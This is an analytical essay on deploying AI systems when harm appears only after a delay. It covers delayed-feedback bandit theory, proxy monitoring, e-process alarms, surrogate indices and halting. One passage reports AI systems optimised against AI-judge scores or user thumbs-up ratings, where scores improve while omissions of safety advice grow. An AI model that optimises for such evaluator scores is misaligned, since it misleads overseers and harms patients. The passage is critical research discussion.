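According to Slivkins and colleagues, greedy choice can succeed when the best option depends on the user in a simple way and users are diverse, because their variety leads the learner to try different options. It also does well when there are very many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that its regret over *T* rounds is of order √*T*, ignoring logarithms, when there are more than about √*T* options. For 10,000 rounds that means more than 100 versions,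 so the result is of little use to a developer choosing among three.

### What a delay costs

When results come late, the learner makes many choices before seeing the first result. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that how much the delay worsens the learner's performance depends on whether the world stays the same in the meantime.

In the stochastic setting it does, so each version's results always follow the same odds. Joulani and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for immediate results, and give it a queue of results for each version. When the algorithm asks for a version, it gets the next unused result from that version's queue. If the queue is empty, the developer serves that version until a result for it arrives. An old result is as good as a new one because nothing has changed. The regret is at most

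(regret without delay) + Σ Δᵢ E[*G*ᵢ],

where *G*ᵢ is the largest number of results for version *i* that are outstanding at any time, in other words its largest pipeline.

In the running example, a decision-maker who follows the visible-harm rule with a harmful system would lose 19 even if results arrived within the month. The six-month lag adds 5 × 19 = 95, because up to five results are outstanding at each choice. This extra term matters little in longer problems with smaller stakes. For two versions that differ by 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, Joulani and colleagues' bound for the standard algorithm UCB1 is about 737 without delay, and a delay of 100 rounds adds 10.

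In the adversarial setting, the losses can change from round to round in the way that is worst for the learner. Attackers who adapt to a model come closest to this. With a delay of *d* rounds, the learner can run *d* + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm and use them in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before it chooses again. Each copy faces only *T*/(*d* + 1) rounds. If a single copy's regret grows like √*T*, the total is

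(*d* + 1) × √(*T*/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1)*T*).

A delay of *d* rounds multiplies the regret by √(*d* + 1), or about 10 when *d* is 100. With full information, where the learner eventually sees how every version would have done, no method can improve on this order of regret in the worst case. This is because an opponent can hold the losses fixed for blocks of *d* + 1 rounds, so that the learner finds out about each block only after it ends.

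Running separate copies of the learner is wasteful in the bandit setting, where a learner receives only the results of its own choices. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that the best achievable regret is of order √((*K* + *d*)*T*), ignoring logarithms, where *K* is the number of versions, *d* is the delay in rounds and *T* is the number of rounds. Their learner picks versions at random and makes a version less likely after each loss that arrives. It adjusts in small steps, so that no version's probability grows by more than a factor of 1 + 1/*d* per round. Over a whole delay, the probability grows by a factor of less than 2.72, so late results still fit the learner's current behaviour reasonably well.

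The table shows the orders of regret over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Versions | No delay | Delay of 100, one learner | Delay of 100, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 1,010 | 1,421 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 10,050 |

The delay makes the regret about seven times as large with two versions but only 41 per cent larger with 100, because the learner needs a long time to try 100 versions even without the delay. With 100 versions, separate copies would give no useful guarantee, since the total loss over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000 anyway when each round's loss is at most 1.

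Having more users does not reduce the regret that delay adds per conversation. A developer with a million conversations a month and a month's lag makes a million choices before the first result arrives. Over a year, the adversarial formula gives an average regret of about √(1/12) = 0.29 per conversation. Ten times as many conversations would multiply both *d* and *T* by ten and leave that figure unchanged. Only a shorter lag or a longer horizon reduces it. If the versions' quality stays constant, the delay adds much less regret, for example less than 0.01 per conversation with two versions that differ by 0.1.

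### Serving the versions in turn

A simple method for the stochastic setting is successive elimination:

1. Serve each remaining version once, in turn.
2. Add any results that have arrived, however old, to the averages. If a version has *n* results, put a margin of √(2 ln *T*/*n*) on either side of its average.
3. Drop any version whose range lies entirely below another's.
4. Repeat with the versions that are left.

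Suppose two versions have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6 over 10,000 rounds. Their confidence ranges separate once the margin on each average is below 0.1, which takes about 1,840 results per version. If results arrive 100 rounds late, the ranges separate 100 rounds later. Half of those extra rounds go to the worse version, so the delay lowers the total score by 50 × 0.2 = 10, compared with about 368 for the testing itself.

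*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) compares successive elimination with UCB, which always serves the version with the highest optimistic estimate. UCB can keep serving one version for a whole delay before poor results arrive, then do the same with the next. With *K* versions and a delay of *d* rounds, the delay can therefore add as much as *Kd* to UCB's regret, but it adds only about *d* under successive elimination. In simulations with 20 versions, UCB did better without delay, and successive elimination did better once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

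They also showed that a few very late results add little regret if lateness is unrelated to the outcome. The delay term can then depend on the median delay instead of the average, which a few extreme cases can inflate. If each result has an even chance of never arriving, regret roughly doubles.

### Results that nobody can trace to a version

A developer may see only a daily total of complaints, some about today's version and some about earlier ones. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this case, in which the learner sees the sum of the results that arrive in each round. One of the paper's examples is a patient whose health changes after several treatments.

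The algorithm serves one version for a long unbroken run, then the next. If results take at most 50 rounds to arrive and a run lasts 500, only the first 50 rounds can include results from the previous version. After each remaining version has had its run, the algorithm averages the results and drops any version that falls too far behind the best. It then halves the gap it tolerates and starts a new set of longer runs. Between the two sets, it serves one of the remaining versions for a while and ignores all results that arrive, so that the results that led to the last elimination do not distort the next comparison.

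If the delays have a known limit of at most √(*T*/*K*) rounds, the regret is of order √(*KT* log *K*) + *K*E[τ], where τ is the delay. This is essentially the regret Joulani and colleagues achieved with labelled results. But the learner must know the average delay, or an upper limit on it, and its runs must be long compared with the delay. A developer who suspects a harm that takes six months to appear may neither know the delay nor have years for long runs. Recording from the start which version served which user is easier.

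### Bad results that arrive later than good ones

The bounds so far assume that good and bad results take equally long to arrive, which is false for many of the outcomes in earlier sections. Missed cancers surface long after detected ones, so early results look too good. Early results for loans look too bad, because a lender learns of defaults before it can confirm good loans.

Suppose version A fails in 5 per cent of cases and version B fails in 10 per cent. Successes for both versions and failures for A are visible immediately, but B's failures take six months to surface. For the first six months, all of B's reported results are successes, compared with 95 per cent of A's, so the worse version looks better.

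Lancewicki and colleagues adapted elimination to this problem. Their algorithm calculates each range twice, once as if every outstanding result were good and once as if every one were bad. After 1,000 uses, B has 900 successes and 100 results outstanding, so its success rate is between 90 and 100 per cent. A's is 95 per cent, so the algorithm keeps both versions until enough failures have appeared to eliminate B.

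The drawback is a longer wait. The delay term in the bound is the time until the share of results still missing falls to a quarter of the gap in quality between versions. For a gap of 5 percentage points, 98.75 per cent of all results must have arrived, so detecting a small difference requires almost complete follow-up. In a simulation with three versions, successes of the best version and failures of the others arrived 5,000 rounds late. UCB favoured the worse versions early on and never made up the loss, while ordinary elimination dropped the best version.

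Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, showed that it can be enough for a learner to count pending results as good. A worse version still falls behind the best one once the missing share of its results is smaller than the gap between their success rates. In the example, B's optimistic rate drops below 95 per cent when more than half of its failures have surfaced. The learner needs no results from the best version.

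But a decision-maker following the visible-harm rule also counts every outstanding result as good. Han's guarantee holds because each bad choice adds at most 1 to the loss. In the running example, however, a single month's use can do harm of 20, and the same assumption led to an expected loss of 3.6.

Some results never arrive, and Han proved that this can make regret grow in proportion to *T* whatever method the developer uses. Suppose that 5 per cent of each version's results stay hidden forever. The hidden results could all be successes for one version and all failures for the others, which would make that version better by 5 points. The developer would see exactly the same data if a different version had the hidden successes, so no amount of use can reveal which version is best.

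Han also simulated a choice among four classifiers of handwritten digits. If users report every error but confirm a correct answer only with probability *p*, a classifier with accuracy μ appears to have accuracy

*p*μ/(1 − μ + *p*μ).

With *p* = 0.05, the best classifier's reported accuracy was 66.1 per cent, lower than that of the two worst, although its true accuracy by the formula was about 97.5 per cent. When this bias affected the two best classifiers, a learner that relied on reported averages did worse over 65,536 rounds than random choice, while Han's method had 18.9 per cent of the regret of random choice. Where reports were only late, or were unbiased in the long run, relying on the averages led to 6 to 15 per cent of the regret of random choice over 16,384 rounds, compared with about 40 per cent for Han's method.

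When the outcome is harm, failures are more likely than successes to stay hidden. If a version is right 80 per cent of the time, and all its successes but only 5 per cent of its failures are discovered, it will appear to be right 98.8 per cent of the time. Han's method cannot correct this because it counts hidden failures as successes. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) describes a related ambiguity, in which a zero can mean either that nothing happened or that the result has not arrived yet. A version's quality takes longer to estimate when its delays have a heavier tail.

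Knowing how delay and outcome are related helps a great deal. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg and Cohen, 2024) studies the case where the delay is proportional to the loss, as with a data packet whose travel time is both the loss and the wait for the result. A longer wait then means a larger loss, so the learner can act before the result arrives. The extra regret from the delay is only the average delay of the best option. This would carry over to AI only if every use eventually produced a report and worse outcomes reliably took longer. But a harmless use of a chatbot may never produce a report, so a long wait can also mean that no harm occurred.

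### Choosing by user, feature or setting

Most developers can do more than choose from a list of unrelated versions. They may serve different versions to different users, compare versions that share features, or adjust a continuous setting such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how much late results worsen decisions in these cases.

When the choice depends on the user, the learner compares policies, which are rules that assign a version to each kind of user. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, found that with *N* candidate policies and a total delay of *D*, added up over all rounds, the best achievable regret is of order

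√(*KT* log *N*) + √(*D* log *N*).

The learner can choose among a large number of policies because the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. A learner that instead relies on a model to predict losses, and updates it after every result, can perform badly when results are delayed. Levy and colleagues constructed a case in which the predictions are perfect with immediate results, but a delay of a single round makes regret grow in proportion to *T*, because the model is accurate only when it has just been updated with the latest result. To rule this out, they require the model's predictions to change little from one update to the next. Their bound also assumes that results arrive in order.

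Liu, Chen and Huang (2026) showed in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* how delay affects the choice of a continuous setting when similar values give similar results. A total delay of *D* adds a term of order √*D* to the regret, ignoring logarithms, even if the delays follow no pattern. For *T* = 10,000 rounds with a delay of 100 each, √*D* is 1,000. If the near-best settings form a one-dimensional range, the regret without delay is of order *T*^(2/3), or about 464, so the delay term is larger.

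When versions share features, a result for one version also provides information about the others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) assumes that the loss is a weighted sum of *n* features. If delays are unrelated to losses, they increase the total excess loss only by the longest average delay of any version, regardless of *n*. If delays depend on losses, this increase is √*n* times as large, or ten times as large with 100 features, and no algorithm can avoid this. Sharing information also means that missing results for one version can bias the estimates for versions whose results arrive promptly.

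*Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extended the model in which larger losses take longer to appear, adding features and options that change from round to round. The advantage of knowing that larger losses take longer disappears in this setting too. Schlisselberg and colleagues then proved that the extra regret can be as large as the longest possible delay, even when the best version's results arrive at once.

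### Large and irreversible harms

These bounds are most useful for many small harms from which people recover, such as unhelpful answers. Most assume that each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, so early mistakes become negligible if the learner continues long enough. In the running example, monthly payoffs range from −19 to 1, which makes every bound 20 times as large. With two options, 24 months and five further choices before the first result, the adversarial formula gives 20 × √(7 × 24), or about 259. That is more than half of the 456 lost by using a harmful system for the whole two years, so the bound would not reassure a hospital. It also covers cases where the harm changes every month, which the example rules out.

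Trying everything once can be disastrous if there is no limit to the possible loss. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either act on a case or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the learner nothing. Cases vary in how unfamiliar they are, and the loss from acting can grow with unfamiliarity. If extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough, a learner that always acts on the first case can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on cases close enough to familiar ones, and its average regret shrinks to zero if the mix of cases stays the same. Caution cannot help if every case is very unfamiliar, because the learner then has no safe way to learn. Their learner sees each result immediately. If results came late, it could act on many more unfamiliar cases before the first bad result arrived.

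Averages are also the wrong measure for a harm that can happen only once. A system with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round looks nearly perfect on average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 0.37. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the rounds' chances instead of adding them. They let the learner ask a mentor what to do and show that, in general, the learner must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the learner's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks can fall towards zero.

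*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows, which is stricter than the usual requirement that average regret per round approach zero. The learner gets information only from a mentor, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe has happened but never how likely it was.

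## Monitoring a system before its outcomes are known

An organisation can monitor a system from the first day of use. During the blind period, before outcomes are known, it can see the cases users submit, the system's answers and how people react to them, but not whether the answers were right. These early signs help only if they change when the harm does, and whether they do depends on what has gone wrong.

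### Three kinds of change

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three changes that can make a medical AI system less accurate. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, for example when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, an outcome becomes more common or less common, but patients with that outcome look the same as before, for example when flu cases rise in winter. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, for example after a change in clinical practice.

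Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a month and flags every scan with a shadow. At first, 200 scans have shadows, and 80 of those patients are sick. The system misses another 20 sick patients among the 800 with clear scans. The table shows what each kind of change could do.

| Month | Scans with shadows | Sick patients | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 200 | 100 | 20 |
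| Inputs change | 400 | 175 | 15 |
| Base rate changes | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| Relation changes | 200 | 100 | 60 |

Someone who counts shadows notices the first two changes immediately but cannot tell them apart. If only the inputs had changed, 300 shadows would mean about 138 sick patients instead of 250. The change they notice may also do little harm. With 400 shadows, the system misses fewer patients than before, although it raises twice as many false alarms.

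The last row could occur if a new form of the disease produces fewer shadows while a harmless condition produces more. The system then misses three times as many patients, but the scans look the same as before, and so do the system's answers, because they depend only on the scans. Any set of scans and answers is equally likely whether or not the relation between scans and disease has changed. By Bayes' rule, the hospital's belief about whether it has changed therefore stays the same, however many scans the hospital collects and whatever it calculates from them.

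The system's own probabilities would not reveal the change either. Past results suggest that a clear scan carries a 2.5 per cent risk of disease, so the hospital would estimate 0.025 × 800 = 20 missed patients both before and after the change. Real scans contain more than one feature, and a change in the disease might leave some trace in them. In fraud, however, criminals deliberately make their transactions look legitimate.

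### What proxies caught in fraud data

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested proxy indicators on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent, made over 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day windows with three proxies: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs, and its uncertainty.

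He then altered the data in three ways. The proxies registered the change in all five windows when he added random noise to three of the inputs, and again when he both added noise and falsified some of the labels marking which transactions were fraudulent. In the third test, he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more fraud as legitimate, which cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6 to 0.2 per cent. The proxies did not register this change in any of the five windows.

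The experiment's design largely determined these results. The noise was so strong that the main measure of input change reached 12.9 to 15.1, far above the alert threshold of 0.25. The perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch subtler changes. In the third test, the proxies could not respond because they never use the labels. The test still illustrates how misleading a monitoring dashboard can be, since every proxy reading was the same as in the unaltered data.

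Solozobov also proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supports a decision. It is a weighted average of the share of decisions with known outcomes (0.2), the freshness of the latest outcomes (0.3), the model's reliability (0.3) and how well the old data represent current cases (0.2). The score falls further if too few outcomes are known or if reliability is too low. The table shows the score during a simulated blind period.

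| Day | No change | Inputs change | Relation and base rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.424 |
| 60 | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.242 |
| 90 | 0.325 | 0.224 | 0.110 |
| 180 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Evidence counts as insufficient when its score falls below 0.5, which happens after about 32 days even if nothing changes. Under the formula, the score starts at about 0.66 and freshness shrinks by 2 per cent a day whatever happens. That shrinkage explains roughly three quarters of the fall to 0.418 by day 60. Solozobov also lowered the required reliability from 0.7 to 0.15 to suit his simple model, which would otherwise have been far below it from the start. The figures therefore don't show when evidence about a real system becomes too weak. During the blind period, an organisation also could not tell the first column from the last, because the difference between them comes from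 outcomes it has not seen.

Solozobov describes four other kinds of proxy that might reveal a changed relation, but did not test them. An organisation can compare differently built models, count how often staff override the system, study early outcomes, or get approximate labels from another source. But models trained on the same data may share a mistake, overrides take days or weeks to increase and can have other causes, and early outcomes may differ from late ones, as they do with loans.

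### How good a proxy has to be

In the original version of the running example, a proxy that showed immediately and with certainty whether the system was safe would remove the need for the pause after the one-month trial and raise the expected total from 11.4 to 15.4.

A realistic proxy makes mistakes. Suppose that it raises an alarm after the first month with probability 0.8 if the system is harmful and 0.1 if it is safe. If there is no alarm, the probability of harm falls from 0.2 to

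0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.053.

Further use is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is harmful is below 0.05, so the organisation should pause even without an alarm, and the proxy adds no value. If the proxy catches 90 per cent of harmful systems, that probability falls to 0.027 when there is no alarm. The organisation can then keep using the system while it waits, and the expected total rises to 13.1. The proxy starts to be useful when it catches about 81 per cent of harmful systems.

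If half of all harmful systems leave no early trace, no collection of proxies can reach that level. Even if the organisation caught all the others and never had a false alarm, the probability of harm when there is no alarm would still be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Before relying on the absence of alarms, an organisation therefore has to judge what share of possible harms its proxies could reveal.

### Alarms that need outcomes

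The alternative is to wait for outcomes and measure performance directly. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how delay affects an alarm based on measured performance. They used a survey about mental health in the technology industry and a model that predicts who has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, each covering 500 people or about 1.7 days, they gradually halved the strength of the link between mental health problems that interfere with work and seeking treatment. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, while tests on the inputs gave no reliable warning.

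The alarm went off when precision was more than five percentage points below its starting value.

| Delay of outcomes | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | none within the simulation |
| One year | none within the simulation |

The simulation covered only about five weeks, so the missing alarms would have come later. The drop at step 6 would have become visible around day 40 with a month's delay, and after about 375 days with a year's delay. By then, the model would have assessed more than 110,000 people.

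This alarm is also unreliable. Each step contained roughly 270 positive predictions, so few that precision could fall by five points by chance. Even if nothing had changed, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 steps would have been nearly one half. With immediate outcomes, the alarm went off at step 6 and then did not go off for the next three steps.

Statisticians can control false alarms with tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. Many of these tests use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. According to *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026), an e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone chooses to stop. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) interprets it as the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis.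 If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A hospital that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, even if it checks every day for years.

In the scan example, the hospital can bet on whether patients with clear scans turn out to be sick. The hypothesis is that 2.5 per cent are, and the hospital bets that the true share is 7.5 per cent, as in the last row of the table. Each sick patient triples the hospital's wealth, because 7.5/2.5 = 3, and each healthy one multiplies it by 92.5/97.5, or about 0.95. If the relation has changed, its wealth reaches 20 after roughly 90 outcomes.

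In such tests, the logarithm of the wealth grows in proportion to the number of outcomes (*Bayes, E-values and Testing*, 2026), so outcomes that have not arrived add nothing. The hospital reads 800 clear scans a month, so it collects 90 cases in three or four days. But if the disease takes six months to show, the alarm also takes six months, and by then the system has missed about 240 more patients than usual. A hospital with ten times as many scans would get its alarm only a few days sooner and miss ten times as many patients.

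The hospital would do better to obtain some outcomes early. If it gave 25 randomly chosen patients with clear scans a thorough test each week, and the results were immediate and accurate, it would have 90 outcomes in less than four weeks. The patients have to be chosen at random because testing only suspicious cases would not show how often the system misses sick patients who look healthy.

Delay can also make these tests invalid. Most of them assume a fixed sequence of cases, but *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that a treatment can affect which outcomes have arrived by a given date, which biases early comparisons. The simplest solution is to wait out the whole delay and count a case only when its full follow-up period has ended. The paper instead compares the total results up to each calendar date,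 without modelling later outcomes. This comparison is valid at any time, but the version that is ahead on a given date may not be ahead once all the outcomes have arrived.

### Surrogate outcomes

A proxy can show that something has changed. Economists estimate the size of a later effect using surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that predict the later outcome. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several of them into a "surrogate index". Their method uses older data to predict the long-term outcome from the early measurements, then compares the predictions for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. They found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the nine-year effect of a job training programme in California.

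A chatbot developer could apply the method as follows. In older records, 30 per cent of heavy users and 10 per cent of other users are lonely a year later. A month after the developer releases a new version to a random group, 30 per cent of that group are heavy users, compared with 20 per cent of those who still have the old version. The predicted increase in loneliness is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02, or two percentage points.

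This estimate is right only if the new version affects loneliness solely by making more people heavy users. If it also raises loneliness among the other users from 10 to 15 per cent, the true increase is 5.5 points. Heavy use must also predict loneliness as it did in the older records. A new model could change that relation, and the developer would not see the change in the early data, just as the hospital could not see a changed disease in its scans.

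Surrogates become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose between versions of a system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of medical AI systems. In its example, an AI that writes up doctors' appointments leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't check for such advice and the team keeps whichever version scores best, the omission can become more common while the scores improve.

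Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another. The same prompt cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. OpenAI had a similar experience in 2025, when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing the chosen version on cases that were not used to choose it, with assessors who do not know the judge's scores.

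### When the system changes the outcomes

People act on a system's predictions, and their actions affect the outcomes later used to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it rates 100 patients as high-risk, and 50 of them would return without further care. If clinicians give all 100 an early follow-up appointment and this prevents half of the returns, only 25 come back. The model's high-risk ratings now appear to be right 25 per cent of the time instead of 50, although they are as good as before. If clinicians then lose trust in the model and stop making the appointments, it will seem to improve while patients do worse.

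Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risk and compared monitoring methods in 12 settings. A method that did not account for the effect of treatment was inconsistent. It detected the change fastest when all patients were affected, partly because the measure it tracked had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, but it was among the slowest in some other settings.

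A hospital can correct for treatment by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If one in 20 high-risk patients has no follow-up appointment, each patient without one counts as 20 patients. This works only if the hospital has recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can verify. It also fails if clinicians treat all high-risk patients alike, which is more likely when the model is accurate.

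The hospital can avoid the first problem by deciding at random who gets an appointment. In the simulations, this sped up detection of changes affecting patients with appointments but slowed detection of changes affecting patients without them. This is because clinicians left to themselves made fewer appointments and so produced more data on patients without one. The most sensitive of the corrected methods tested for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients. It worked about as well without randomisation, but its results are harder to interpret than a simple accuracy figure. The simulations assume that each outcome is known before the next patient arrives, so a real hospital would have to add the 30-day wait.

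To find out whether patients do better with the system than without it, a hospital needs a holdout group, a random set of cases that people handle without the AI. Suppose the hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 5 to 6 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With half of all patients in the holdout, it needs about 16,300 patients, including 8,150 treated without the AI. With a tenth in the holdout, it needs about 45,300, including 4,500 treated without the AI. The smaller holdout withholds the tool from fewer people, but the comparison takes 2.8 times as long and exposes five times as many patients to the AI in the meantime.

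With the running example's figures, holding out a tenth of patients gives up 0.1 a month if the system is safe and avoids a loss of 1.9 a month if it is harmful. If the harm is loss of skill, the hospital would have to hold out clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who uses the AI for nine cases out of ten may still lose much of their practice at working without it.

### Monitoring in clinical practice

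Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, include a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure does not measure how much monitoring takes place, since hospitals may monitor tools that lack a plan or ignore a plan that exists. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as mostly manual, sporadic and reactive. It often relies on averages, which can hide a decline in one group of patients.

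Work from 2026 suggests that practice is improving slowly. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working system that combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring, but says such examples remain rare. It also mentions a plan for monitoring AI note-taking that covered 8,527 appointments. The plan measured time spent on notes and clinicians' burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate.

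The findings are similar outside medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI systems in use. Many present prototypes or controlled experiments, and fewer test a tool over a long period of real use. One phishing detection system identified drift within 18 seconds by tracking the inputs and how the model used them, so this speed would not help with a harm that only outcomes reveal.

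*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track the system's stability and drift, and hospitals, which check safety in their own workflow. According to the paper, complaints and serious incidents, which some laws require developers to report, are unlikely to be enough on their own. Ideally, monitoring would include patients' health outcomes, but different organisations hold the data and cannot easily combine them. Shared registries may help, and Nirujan and colleagues include one for medical imaging AI in their review.

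Regulators have not yet settled how much evidence is enough to support the use of AI judges. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices asks manufacturers to justify their reference standard and keep test data separate, but sets no thresholds for AI judges. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 did not compare them with any human expert.

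### A monitoring plan

An organisation can settle most of these questions before release. The steps below use the radiation clinic studied by Ehsan and colleagues as an example.

1. List the harms, including those that no current measurement would show. At the clinic, these would include faulty dose plans and the loss of manual planning skill.
2. Estimate the blind period for each harm. At the clinic, it may be days for a faulty plan but was six to nine months for the loss of skill. If its length is unknown, it is safer to plan for the longest plausible one.
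3. Choose an early measurement for each harm and write down what it cannot reveal. Planning speed with the AI reveals nothing about manual skill, whereas a timed manual plan each month measures it directly. If a measurement also serves to choose between versions, the clinic needs a separate one for monitoring.
4. Set thresholds according to the stakes. The clinic has to decide how much slower manual planning may become, how likely a false alarm may be, and how many results it needs before a good result counts as reassuring.
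5. Decide in advance what happens if the evidence is insufficient. For example, if planners have not completed enough timed plans by month six, the clinic could halve its use of the AI until they have.

Without the last step, the system stays in use when evidence is missing, as it does under the visible-harm rule. The fallback also needs testing both before release and during use, because returning to manual planning gets harder as people lose the skills for it.

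## Deciding to halt, and whether to restart

Suppose the system in the running example is harmful and the organisation has used it every month from the start. The first harm of 20 appears just before the choice for month 7. The organisation needs a month to react, so it uses the system for seven months and causes harm of 140. The remaining 120 will appear whatever it does next. Even if it had reacted at once, another 100 would still have appeared.

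Halting is still right, because each further month of use would bring a net loss of 19. Harm from past use that has yet to appear can no longer be prevented, so it does not affect this loss or the decision to halt. After long and steady use, this remaining harm averages the monthly harm times the average delay, here 20 × 6 = 120, even if the delay varies. The organisation should therefore expect harm to keep appearing after a halt, which does not mean the halt has failed.

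Other measures may still help people the system has already affected. A hospital that withdraws a tool for reading mammograms can have doctors reread the scans from the past seven months. If this prevented half of the remaining harm in the example, it would be worth 60, about as much as halting three months sooner. But the hospital can do this only if it recorded which scans the tool read.

### What silence shows

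An organisation may also halt because of a suspicion, or pause after a trial, without having seen any harm. Whether seeing no harm afterwards should reassure it, and how much, depends on how long harm takes to appear.

Suppose that it uses the system for one month and then waits. With the original fixed delay, silence means nothing before month six. Now let the delay be random, with a mean of six months. Harm that has not yet appeared is equally likely to appear in any coming month, however long the wait has already been (statisticians call this an exponential delay). A harmful system then stays silent for *t* months with probability e^(−*t*/6), and by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is harmful is

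0.2e^(−*t*/6) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−*t*/6)).

| Months of silence | Random delay, mean six months | Fixed delay of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0 |

With the random delay, the probability that the system is harmful takes a little over nine months to fall below 0.05, where full use becomes worthwhile. It would fall faster if the system were used during the wait. If each month's harm had its own random delay, the probability would fall to 0.08 after three months of continuous use with no visible harm, compared with six months after a single month of use. But a harmful system would cause harm of 60 in three months of use, instead of 20 in one.

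These figures assume that the delay is known. If its mean were 24 months, a year without visible harm would lower the probability only to 0.13. An exponential delay also assumes that harm that has not yet appeared is as likely to appear in the first month as in any later one. At the radiation clinic, skill faded gradually, so a first quarter without visible harm was weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

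### A catastrophe that may already be under way

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, apply this kind of reasoning to a catastrophe that can happen only once. A planner controls a stock, such as the number of infected people or the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Once the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe is certain to follow after an exponentially distributed delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but never sees when it was triggered. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack the skater can still turn back, and the damage when the ice breaks depends on how far away the shore is.

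Because of the delay, the planner has to estimate what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past, the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. If the stock has grown in steps, the legacy is

π = *A*/(1 − *F* + *A*), with *A* = Σ *f*ₖe^(−λ*a*ₖ).

*F* is the initial probability that the threshold lies below the highest level the stock has ever reached. Step *k* took place *a*ₖ months ago and accounts for *f*ₖ of that probability. λ is 1 divided by the mean delay. For continuous growth, the sum becomes an integral. If there is only one step, with *f* = *F* = 0.2 and λ = 1/6, the formula is the one used for the table and gives the same values, 0.13 after three months and 0.03 after twelve.

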